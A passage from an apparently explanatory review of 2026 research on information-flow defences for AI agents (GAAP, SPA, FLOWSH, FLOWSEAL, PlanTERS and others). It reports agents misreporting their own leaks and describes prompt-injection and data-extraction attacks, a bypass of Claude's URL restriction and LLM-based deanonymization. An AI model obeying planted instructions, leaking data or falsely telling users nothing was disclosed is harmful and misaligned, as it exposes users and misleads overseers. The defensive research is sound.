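result     = airline.check_in(birth_date, rewards)
```

GAAP then handles the request in these steps:

1. The model writes the plan using only the names of the private items. GAAP holds the values in a separate database.
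2. If an item is missing, GAAP asks the user for its value and stores it under a name such as "date of birth". That name is also the item's label.
3. Before contacting the airline, GAAP looks in a second database for permission to share each item with that airline. If it finds no entry, it pauses and asks the user, then saves the answer for next time. The user can also allow a disclosure just once.
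4. GAAP makes the call and records in a disclosure log which items the airline received.

The log matters when a service sends private data back to the agent. Suppose the user later asks the agent to fetch the check-in confirmation and email it to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number that the airline received earlier. An ordinary permission check would only prompt the user to approve sharing the confirmation, so the user would have to remember what was in it. GAAP uses the log to label the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number, and prompts the user to approve sharing that number specifically.

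For a service s, let D(s) be the items that the log says s has received, and let N be the items that this particular call can never return. The label on the response is then, in outline:

label(response) = {this response} ∪ (D(s) − N)

N comes from annotations, which are short descriptions of how each tool handles data. An annotation for a restaurant might specify that an order receipt lists the food but never the customer's password. Without an annotation, GAAP assumes that a service may return everything it has ever received. Annotations also identify recipients. For example, an email goes to the person in its "to" field, so permission to write to Omar does not cover anyone else. Stanley and colleagues say that annotating a server takes minutes, and they hope that volunteers will maintain a public library of annotations.

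GAAP also covers the implicit flows that FIDES leaves out. In one of the team's attacks, a planted instruction tells the agent to call one tool if the user has diabetes and a different tool if not. Neither call contains medical data, but anyone who can see which tool ran can tell whether the user has diabetes. GAAP gives every step in both branches the label of the condition until the branches rejoin. If it blocks a call, the plan continues with an error message that carries the same label, so the block itself reveals nothing.

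Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model revise its plan after seeing a result. GAAP treats the company that runs the model as another recipient, so showing the model a result also requires permission. Every step of the new plan then inherits the labels of whatever the model saw.

### What GAAP's tests measured

The team assembled 20 tasks, such as ordering food and filling in a tax form, and tried seven attacks on them using GPT-5.6-Sol. None succeeded against GAAP, while all seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded against an agent whose tool calls were reviewed by a second model, and five against Conseca, which enforces rules that a model writes for each task. The team did not run these attacks on CaMeL, because that would have required putting the private data in CaMeL's prompt. The results therefore do not show that GAAP protects data better than other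 label-based systems.

GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent, but 10% fewer tasks on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns. In both tests, the team assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't include failures that a user's refusal would cause.

Some failures occurred because the model wrote instructions before seeing the data. In one task, the plan used a quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a TechServices password. That model picked a message from a suspicious address, and the rest of the plan used the message without checking it. In another task, the plan allowed only one purchase attempt, but the shop replied that the customer had to enter a one-time code and try again.

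When GAAP saved the user's permissions, it asked an average of 1.5 questions per task across 100 tasks, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save them. One early task needed 57 questions without saved permissions and 7 with them. However, a language model generated 80 of the tasks as variations on the other 20, which gave saved permissions more chances to help. Running AgentDojo and AgentDyn cost 2.9 times as much with GAAP as with the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

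GAAP leaves several risks to the user. It treats the request itself as public, so users should write "given my age" instead of stating their age. A saved permission covers an item and a recipient but not a purpose. If a user allows the agent to send their medical history to a clinic for treatment, the agent can send it to that clinic again for any other reason, which contextual integrity might forbid. GAAP also has no integrity check, so a planted instruction could still make the agent cancel the flight, as long as the cancellation disclosed nothing new.

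### SPA: saved results with their labels

An untrusted result can also do harm long after the agent reads it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has changed the account number on the invoice and added a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The hidden instruction might then hijack the agent. Even if it doesn't, an agent following a sensible plan would send the money to the attacker's account.

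SPA, which Girrens and Wang released in August, stores three things for every result: its value, its label and a short description. When the model plans a later task, it sees only the description, which gives the format of the result, what it represents and which request produced it. For Tuesday's payment, this works as follows:

1. From the description, the model recognises that the saved invoice is the one the user means. It writes a complete plan to retrieve the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
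2. Before running anything, SPA restores the invoice's untrusted label and works out the label of every value in the plan.
3. The payment tool requires trusted input, but the account number is untrusted. SPA rejects the whole plan.

SPA doesn't let the model revise a rejected plan, because repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. It applies the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules to each piece of data sent to a tool, using that tool's confidentiality limit and required integrity level.

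Anything inside an "if" or a loop also takes on the label of the data that controls that "if" or loop. SPA can check every branch in advance because its planning language has only six kinds of step. Dorothy and Peter Denning described a similar certification in 1977, but SPA applies it to a plan that a language model has just written.

The protection is expensive, since SPA would reject Tuesday's payment even if the invoice were genuine. Girrens and Wang measured the cost on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version, which splits each task into a conversation of two to five requests that build on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model:

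| Test and setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, no label checks, saved values shown to the model | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The remaining 0.2% includes two travel tasks that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plans.

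These results show the drawbacks of the checks more clearly than their benefits. Planning before reading anything had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the labels could stop only a few more. Showing saved values to the model should have exposed it to Monday's hidden instructions, yet it barely increased the number of successful attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks they used hardly test delayed harm.

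Hiding the saved values made them only a little harder to use. When an earlier step had saved the needed result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

### Notes that the agent writes itself

An attacker may not need to get a complete instruction into an agent's memory. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants harmless-looking pieces of an instruction in several sources. The agent combines the pieces in a summary and saves it as its own note. A digital signature would prove that the agent wrote the note, but not where the ideas came from.

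SPA gives a summary the labels of everything that went into it. MemLineage tries to be less strict. It records which earlier entries influenced each note and estimates the strength of each influence from 0 to 1. If a chain of strong influences leads back to an outside source, the note counts as untrusted. The agent can still recall the note, but can't use it to justify a sensitive action such as a bank transfer.

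The difficulty is deciding what counts as strong. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose estimate starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth link, the estimate is:

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.30 would work for a single summary, but would lose track of the source by the fifth summary in a chain. The researchers recommend 0.10 or lower for chains that long, though a lower threshold will also restrict more harmless notes. In a small test with an agent deliberately made easy to fool, all six attacks succeeded when memory had only signatures, and none succeeded with MemLineage. MemLineage doesn't deal with confidentiality, so it would not stop Jane's assistant from sending a saved note about the design to an outsider.

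### FLOWSH: labels on files

Many agents, especially those that write software, run programs through a command line called a shell. A label system can check an email before it is sent because the recipient and text are visible, but a shell command is harder to judge in advance. A short command may start a program that opens hundreds of files, downloads a script and runs it.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), posted at the end of November, offers a solution, a shell that watches what a command does. The team is from Microsoft, the CISPA research centre in Germany and a company called Sphex. Their example is much like Jane's, except that the planted text tells the agent to install a comparison tool, which overwrites protected files and sends the design to the attacker.

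FLOWSH treats each command like this:

1. It runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach only monitored files and network connections. The command starts with the agent's context label.
2. A monitor in the operating system detects every file that the command opens for reading. FLOWSH joins each file's label to the command's label.
3. All network traffic goes through a proxy. Before sending a request, the proxy checks whether the command's current label allows data to go to that site. It then adds the site's own label, because the command is about to read the reply.
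4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks the changes and either applies them or asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
5. FLOWSH stores the command's final label with every file it has changed, and attaches the same label to any text the command returns to the agent.

The command's final label is therefore a join:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

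If Jane's assistant used the shell to combine the papers with the design document, the resulting file would be labeled (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}). The file would still have that label in a new session a week later, even if the computer had restarted or someone had renamed the file. FLOWSH gives unlabeled files a default label. In the tests, that default was untrusted and readable only by the user, which is safer than the "trusted and public" default in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

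FLOWSH has to treat files and network requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't take back a message. Even a request to read a page counts as sending a message. FLOWSH blocks a forbidden request before it is sent and reports the blocked site to the agent, which can then ask the user for permission and run the command again.

*ActPlane* (2026) describes a similar monitor that labels processes, files and network connections and never removes the labels during a session. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper does not explain how file labels would carry over to the next session or how a user could approve an exception.

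### Fewer approvals, and fewer completed tasks

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks they had written and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They ran each task three times and compared FLOWSH with four alternatives:

- A **lax sandbox** allows everything, so a careful user has to approve every command.
- A **standard sandbox**, based on Claude Code's settings, protects important files and restricts the agent to commonly used sites. It still needs approval for each command, since those sites could receive private data.
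- A **strict sandbox** makes files read-only and allows connections only to software repositories. It never asks.
- **Agent-level labels** work without any monitoring inside the shell, so every command needs approval.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
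| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Agent-level labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. In 21 of the 267 Terminal-Bench runs, the task failed because it needed a server or similar program to keep running, but FLOWSH stops every program when its command ends.

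The larger saving, on Terminal-Bench, is less informative because the team labelled the benchmark's files as trusted and public, which left little to protect and few reasons to ask for approval. Office tasks that mixed untrusted and private data, like Jane's, needed about 2.5 approvals per completed task.

The researchers also turned 11 of the office tasks into 19 attacks. They assumed the worst about the model: once it had read the planted text, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. With no one available to approve anything, the results were:

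| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Agent-level labels | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

FLOWSH completed all 18 runs of the office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that mixed untrusted and private data. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27, so an agent doing work like Jane's still needs a person to give them.

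No attacks succeeded against any of the systems when approvals were available, but the approver in those tests was a program that made no mistakes, whereas real users make them, especially when they see many requests. FLOWSH may reduce these mistakes by requesting approval less often. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request concerned the attack itself, so the user would not have had to approve a series of harmless requests first. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether this improves people's decisions.

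Each shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

### Measuring autonomy

FLOWSH's count of approvals builds on the two measures that Kolluri and colleagues used to test PRUDENTIA. They define autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without asking a person. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that fail the policy and so need approval. Then, for a set of n tasks:

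approval load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n

TCR is the task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without help. The approval load excludes failed tasks because failing agents often repeat a blocked action many times, and a real user would soon stop them.

The results with o3-mini and o4-mini understate what planning around the labels can achieve. With GPT-5, a stronger model, PRUDENTIA did much better on AgentDojo:

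| Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | No limit on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and checks | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

FIDES and the basic agent with labels needed about the same number of approvals, but FIDES's requests came from fewer tasks, and it completed far more tasks without any. PRUDENTIA could finish almost every task it was capable of with at most one question per task.

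PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, and no attacks succeeded. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to act on anything a stranger had written.

Approval counts are hard to compare unless the systems meet the same standard of security. In GAAP's tests, Conseca averaged 0.2 questions per task to GAAP's 1.5, partly because Conseca's model often classified disclosures as safe without asking the user. Some attacks on Conseca succeeded. The count also doesn't reflect how much each approval permits. Endorsing PRUDENTIA's ten-item email counts as one approval, but a mistake there could allow ten harmful actions.

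### What each system trusts and what it could miss

| System | Where it keeps labels | What it relies on | A leak it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP | With each named item and in the disclosure log | The user's permissions and the annotations for each tool | Private details that the user types into a request |
| SPA | With each saved result | The user's request and the limits set for each tool | An email to the wrong colleague, if the mail tool may handle private data |
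| FLOWSH | With each file | The labels on files and websites, and the programs outside its sandbox | A mistaken upload by an agent that has read only trusted data |

FLOWSH's gap comes from the policy used in its tests, which allowed private data to go to any site as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the command. An administrator can remove that exception, but more approvals would then be needed. SPA has no such exception, but it sets one confidentiality limit for each tool, so it can't distinguish Omar from anyone else who is sent mail with the same tool. GAAP can, because it stores permissions by recipient.

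The systems also differ in how they label data that leaves and returns. Suppose Jane lets her assistant upload the design document to an online translation service, and a later session downloads the translation. GAAP would find the upload in its log, label the translation as derived from the design document, and ask before sending it to anyone new. SPA would keep the right label on any copy it had saved itself, but a fresh download would get only the label of the new request and the standard label for that tool. FLOWSH labels downloads by website, and in the tests it treated replies from every site as public, so with that setting the translation could go to anyone.

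GAAP's log would not help against an instruction to delete the translation, but FLOWSH's integrity check could stop the deletion if the file were protected. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems that check integrity, but have not tested this.

The log also covers only what passes through GAAP. If the airline gives a passport number to a partner hotel, and the agent later receives it from the hotel, GAAP can label it only as the hotel's response. GAAP would still prompt the user before forwarding that response, but the user would have to notice that it contains the passport number.

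## 2026: deciding which disclosures count as leaks

Longer-lasting labels do not determine what an agent should be allowed to reveal. Suppose a colleague asks Jane's assistant when she is free this afternoon. Only Jane may read her calendar, so a reply listing her free times fails the confidentiality check, even though Jane wants the assistant to send it. Noninterference would also forbid the reply because it depends on private data.

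Some models handle such requests well. In one of Goel and Gurevych's tests, the calendar listed a cancer follow-up, a harassment complaint and an interview with a competitor. Claude Opus 4.7 sent the colleague the busy times and left out the titles. But Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MNC* that removing words such as "medical" from a schedule may not hide the reason for an absence, because the pattern of times can reveal it. A single free time could be enough for someone who only needs to arrange a meeting.

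Declassification permits exceptions like this, but someone has to decide which ones to allow. FLOWSEAL, from September 2026, lets the data's owner decide, while PlanTERS, from November, derives the decision from the task.

### Requests that look like ordinary work

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) began *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* by attacking defences that rely on the model's judgement. Several of these defences were prompts based on *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), which used simulated conversations to improve attacks and defences against each other. An early prompt told the agent to get the data owner's consent before sharing anything sensitive, and attackers responded by impersonating the owner. A later prompt set out a strict procedure in which the agent must check who is requesting information, ask the owner, and accept only a reply from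 the owner's own account.

The procedure starts only if the model detects a request for information. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that don't look like one. In their main example, an agent's files contain the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants it.

- **Joint work:** Emily shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its part. The agent sees this as collaboration and writes down what it knows about Mark's health.
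- **Disclosure by omission:** Emily lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The entries it declines to delete are the true ones.
- **Split channels:** A message asks the agent only to confirm that a job is done, while a shared page asks for the details. The agent does not connect the two.

None of these attacks uses prompt injection. Disclosure by omission resembles Fenton's program, which leaked a secret through the assignments it skipped. The agent doesn't have to write anything confidential, so a filter on its new text may find nothing. But Emily has to guess the true facts before she can list them, so this attack can only confirm what she already suspects.

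### FLOWSEAL: a check outside the conversation

FLOWSEAL, the defence that Shim and colleagues built, works like this:

1. The system registers each sensitive record with its owner, its text and the people allowed to receive it. The owner can do this by hand, or software can work it out from email senders, contact lists and file permissions.
2. An interceptor, which is ordinary software between the model and its tools, scans everything the agent reads for registered records. If the agent combines two records in a summary, the recipient must be allowed to receive both.
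3. The interceptor examines every call that writes or shares something. It lets the call through if the recipient is authorised, and refuses it if the recipient is on a blocked list.
4. For any other recipient, it sends the protected records and the proposed text to a separate language model, the checker. The checker answers SAFE or BLOCKED. Its instructions are to block text that reveals, paraphrases, confirms or denies a record.
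5. After a block, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The agent also has a prompt explaining the rules and tools for requesting consent, but the interceptor runs even if the agent ignores them. The checker does not receive the conversation, so Emily cannot argue with it.

The checker can catch disclosure by omission when the agent saves the tidied list, because the true entries in it match the protected records. This depends on how the tools work, since FLOWSEAL runs any call outside its lists of reading, writing and sharing functions without checking it. Whoever installs FLOWSEAL must therefore list deletions as writes.

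Let c be the content of a message, d its destination and ℓ the label of each. FLOWSEAL allows the message only if:

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or checker(c, d) = SAFE

The sign ⊑ means information may flow from the label on the left to the label on the right. The first condition is Bell–LaPadula's rule for writing, and the second allows declassification. Shim and colleagues prove that protected content cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The same theorem would hold for a checker that always returned SAFE, so the protection depends on how accurate the checker is.

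### How well the checker judges

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the three attacks leaked these shares of the sensitive items:

| Attack | Strict consent procedure in the prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure by omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL's leak rate ranged from 0% to 3.3% across the study's eight attacks. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, while the best alternative, the early consent prompt, completed 75.9% and the strict procedure completed 44.7%. Results were similar when the agent was GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the study included no models from late 2026.

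Both leakage and task completion depend on the checker. With a replacement that always answered BLOCKED, leakage in the joint-work attack was 1.3%, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks. With one that always answered SAFE, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks and leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items.

The team also tested the disclosure-by-omission attack on live Gmail and Notion accounts. It leaked 34.7% of the items against PrivacyChecker and none against FLOWSEAL. In PrivacyChecker, a model gives advice that the agent can ignore. The test counted only facts copied word for word as leaks.

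These results provide little evidence about requests like the one for Jane's free times, because the ordinary tasks did not require any private data. In one, Emily asks for general advice on supporting Mark. Shim and colleagues ran a separate test in which sharing was correct and the owner would agree if asked. FLOWSEAL released only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the prompt-based defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. FLOWSEAL is therefore much better at refusing strangers than at sharing records that the owner would have approved.

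The checker sometimes misses a fact that the agent has reworded. It cannot protect a record that nobody registered, and one health detail leaked this way. An attacker might also spread a fact over several messages that each look harmless. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection.

They also did not test FIDES. Ordinary software runs its checks, although they describe it as leaving enforcement to the model. If the diagnosis had a reader set that excluded Emily, FIDES's confidentiality check would block all three attacks once the diagnosis was in the agent's context, but it would also block the general advice. FLOWSEAL can let the advice through because its checker examines what the text reveals, which a label does not record.

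### MNC: choosing the smallest sufficient answer

FLOWSEAL's checker approves or rejects text that the agent has already written. MNC, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, chooses what to send from a list of options supplied by the application. For a meeting request, the options might be a full explanation of the user's schedule, a redacted summary, or one free time. Let D be the options that satisfy the rules and contain enough for the recipient's task. MNC chooses:

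d* = the option in D with the lowest estimated risk

It might send the organiser one free time, for use in that exchange only, and forbid the receiving software to forward or save it. These limits stay attached to the message, and anything derived from it can have tighter limits but not looser ones. In tests where MNC and a filter released identical text, MNC blocked later forwarding and storage that the filter allowed. One version also adds up the risk of successive answers, so a series of small disclosures can't reveal the reason for an absence.

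The developer has to write the options and rules for each kind of request. MNC finds the least revealing of those options, which may still reveal more than necessary.

### PlanTERS: comparing an agent with itself

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) looks for a way to judge disclosures without writing release rules for every task. The resulting framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that, like CaMeL, fix their plan before reading any untrusted content. A monitor allows or refuses each tool call.

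PlanTERS compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in the content it reads. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker using prompt injection can learn only what they could also learn from the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre, which compares a chip that runs instructions before knowing whether they are needed with one that runs them in order.

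Dongol gives two examples. In the first, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. In the second, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the attacker's instruction asks for that too.

| What the agent sends | Could an email make the reference agent send it? | Verdict |
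|---|---|---|
| Alice's calendar | Yes, a genuine meeting request | Secure |
| Alice's reset code | No | Leak |

The model follows the attacker's instructions in both cases. In the first, the attacker gains nothing because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar.

To state this exactly, let A(r) be the content that the attacker supplies in a run r, O(r) what the attacker observes, and S(r) the secrets. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker content but different observations:

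A(r₁) = A(r₂) and O(r₁) ≠ O(r₂)

The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair, the reference agent has runs v₁ and v₂ that start with the same memory and satisfy:

S(v₁) = S(r₁), S(v₂) = S(r₂), A(v₁) = A(v₂) and O(v₁) ≠ O(v₂)

The attacker's content must be the same in v₁ and v₂ but may differ from the content in r₁ and r₂, so a genuine meeting request can replace the planted instruction.

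That freedom can make the definition too lenient. Suppose the plan is to read a guess from the attacker and reply whether it matches a password, but a planted instruction makes the agent send the whole password. Given any two possible passwords, the attacker could learn from the reference agent which is correct by guessing one of them. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, although it reveals the whole password and the reference agent reveals only one bit per guess. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which rejects this agent by requiring that the attacker's input to the reference agent not depend on the secrets.

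### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that takes away a set of tools, R, as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Every plan is relatively secure under this monitor if:

- each instruction that the model obeys results in a single call to a tool in R;
- no later trusted input gives those tools back;
- the model's choice of when to obey follows a schedule fixed in advance, so it does not depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers;
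- the attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no planted instruction to follow. Afterwards, the monitor refuses every call that such an instruction can produce. The reference agent waits during each refused call, and then both agents continue with the same step of the plan. The attacker sees the same messages from both. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program.

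The timing of the revocation matters, as three versions of the same agent show:

| Order of steps | What a planted instruction could send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, revoke the mail tool | The secret |
| Read the email, revoke the mail tool, read a secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Revoke the mail tool, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

The condition about single calls also matters because a planted instruction that could run a short program might copy a secret into text the plan was about to send anyway. Revoking tools would not stop this, because the plan itself makes the call. Running the program in a sandbox that discards its changes would stop it, as long as the monitor also refused the program's own calls and reads.

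An assistant that answers one email after another needs its mail tool back each time. If it regains the tool while an old email is still in its context, an instruction in that email can make it use the tool. The agent should therefore start a fresh session, with an empty context, before regaining the tool. This can still fail if the agent has a long-term memory. Dongol modelled a 2024 attack in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory, which was then loaded into every later conversation. Revoking the tool works in that case only if the system treats loading the memory as another untrusted read.

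Security of this kind can make the agent less useful. An agent that must reply to an email after reading it cannot do so if the monitor has revoked its mail tool. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and cannot reply either. Even a monitor that refused every call would therefore satisfy relative security.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

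User approval can let an agent act after reading untrusted content, but the result depends on what the user approves. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice's agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

If Alice's approval unlocks the mail tool for one message, a planted instruction can make the agent send private data to the attacker first. The monitor then blocks Alice's own reply because the approval has been used up.

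If Alice approves the exact reply, no other text can go out. Dongol proved this design relatively secure against planted instructions to send mail, provided the attacker cannot observe timing and the model does not keep following them forever.

An attacker who can time the agent's messages can still learn a small amount. Suppose the planted instruction asks the agent to send a private value. The monitor allows that call only if the value is identical to the approved reply, and the reply then leaves one step early. The attacker can therefore tell from the timing whether the two match. This bit is usually worth little, but the reference agent would not have revealed it.

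### Harm without a leak

Relative security covers only what an attacker learns. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) adds relative integrity, which tests what an attacker can make the agent do. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The extra payment reveals nothing, so the agent passes relative security, but it fails relative integrity because the reference agent would pay only once.

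Relative integrity still allows a bill to redirect the payment by including an instruction to pay someone else. A bill that named the attacker as the payee would have had the same effect, so in Dongol's view the weakness is that the plan pays whoever the bill names. A list of approved payees would fix this.

A support desk that uses a language model to check the credentials in customers' emails can pass both tests and still be unsafe. In recordings from Tensor Trust, a game in which players write messages to try to get into accounts guarded by a language model, Dongol found one short phrase that opened 43 accounts with 36 different access codes among them. An honest customer with the right code could have received any one of the replies. But no honest message would open two accounts with different codes, and a third property, relative robustness, detects this. Comparing the credential in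 ordinary code fixes the problem because the model no longer decides who gets in.

### Release rules or a fixed plan

FLOWSEAL blocks messages while an agent is running, whereas relative security is a standard for judging an agent's design. They can also disagree about the same disclosure:

| Disclosure | FLOWSEAL | Relative security |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's calendar, to someone requesting a meeting | Should block it until Alice consents | Accepts it, because her plan sends it |
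| Alice's reset code, after a planted instruction | Should block it if someone has registered the code | Counts it as a leak |
| Priya's sales figures, to Marco by mistake | Should block them if someone has registered them | Accepts them if the plan itself sends them |

FLOWSEAL requires someone to register the records and write release rules that say who may receive them. It also relies on a language model to recognise the records in new text, but it works with agents that choose each step as they go.

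PlanTERS needs no list of permitted disclosures, but it assumes the plan is correct. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, which Codex and FIDES don't have, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Dongol also excludes tools whose answer depends on the question. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine could read a secret in the query and choose the reply based on it.

Both approaches leave out side channels, which can disclose private information even when an agent's messages contain none. *AgentTell* (2026) tested what websites can learn from the pages that browser agents open. In one case, Claude opened a guide for Premium subscribers, revealing the user's subscription to the site. FLOWSEAL would treat opening the page as a read and allow it. If the user's task led the agent to that page, the reference agent would open it too, so relative security would accept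 the disclosure.

An agent's own account of what it disclosed can be wrong, so disclosures need a separate check. Claude told the user that it had not shared the plan name with the site. *AgentTell* found that 34.5% of 4,663 sessions in which agents leaked private facts ended with the agent telling the user that it had disclosed no personal or account details.

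## 2026: why limiting agents to public information does not bound everyone

FLOWSEAL and PlanTERS control what an agent with secrets can reveal. Giving the agent no secrets seems simpler. A public-only agent may read only public information, so an attacker who takes it over should find nothing to steal. Removing private data breaks Willison's lethal trifecta and satisfies Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, even if the agent still reads strangers' web pages and sends messages.

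### What the argument establishes

The join supports the argument:

everyone ∩ everyone = everyone

However many public pages the agent reads, its context label stays public, so it may send anything it writes to anyone.

Noninterference gives a stronger result. Let x be everything the agent receives, including its instructions, the request, saved notes and tool results. Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible versions of a secret, such as Jane's battery design. If x is the same in both cases, then for any sequence of actions π:

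Pr[π | x, s₁] = Pr[π | x, s₂]

An agent limited to public information can't reveal the design through its messages or its choice of which tools to call. This is an inference from the definition of noninterference, which covers the choice of tools, unlike FIDES's explicit secrecy. It holds for any model, even one that an attacker fully controls. The result doesn't cover integrity, so a hijacked public-only agent could still post spam.

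Jane can use this by searching for papers in a session that cannot open her files, so that a hidden line cannot make the agent reveal the design document. But the guarantee holds only if x does not depend on the secret, and restricting the agent's tools is not enough to ensure that.

### What the user types and what the agent remembers

Suppose Jane asks an assistant limited to public information for papers on ceramic separators that survive 90 °C, because her unannounced design uses one. Her request puts part of the design into the assistant's context, even though the assistant has not opened any files. FIDES (by default) and Stanley and colleagues' GAAP would still treat the request as public, so Jane has to check for confidential details every time she types.

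Memory can also give an agent private data. Willison (July 2026) explained that an ordinary Claude chat has private data because Claude remembers the user's past conversations. Claude can also open web pages. These may contain planted instructions, and their owners can see the addresses Claude requests. Anthropic had tried to prevent leaks by letting Claude open only exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. Ayush Paul found a way around this restriction and got Claude to leak what it remembered.

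A cautious system could label every request as readable only by Jane until she releases it. The label after the assistant reads some public papers would then be:

{Jane} ∩ everyone = {Jane}

The confidentiality check would block the next search until Jane approved the search terms. This corrects the label, but Jane would have to review every search.

She can also reveal information about the document without typing a word from it. Suppose the assistant uses public sources to list eight designs that a company like hers might be developing, and Jane tells it to look into the third. Her choice carries up to three bits of information about the real design, and the assistant's later searches will all be about the design she chose.

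### Private facts from public text

A public-only agent can also produce private information from public facts alone. The join does not prevent this because it labels any combination of public facts as public. Language models make it easy to combine scattered facts, which people have long been able to do by hand.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent could identify people from what they had posted online. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an agent with web search and asked it who the person was.

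The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably makes the task look easier than it usually is, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide.

They also tried the method on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The team had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

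For larger collections, the team divided the work into four stages:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts.
2. Software searches a set of known profiles for those with similar details.
3. A language model compares the best candidates with the posts.
4. The system estimates its confidence and gives no answer if it is too low.

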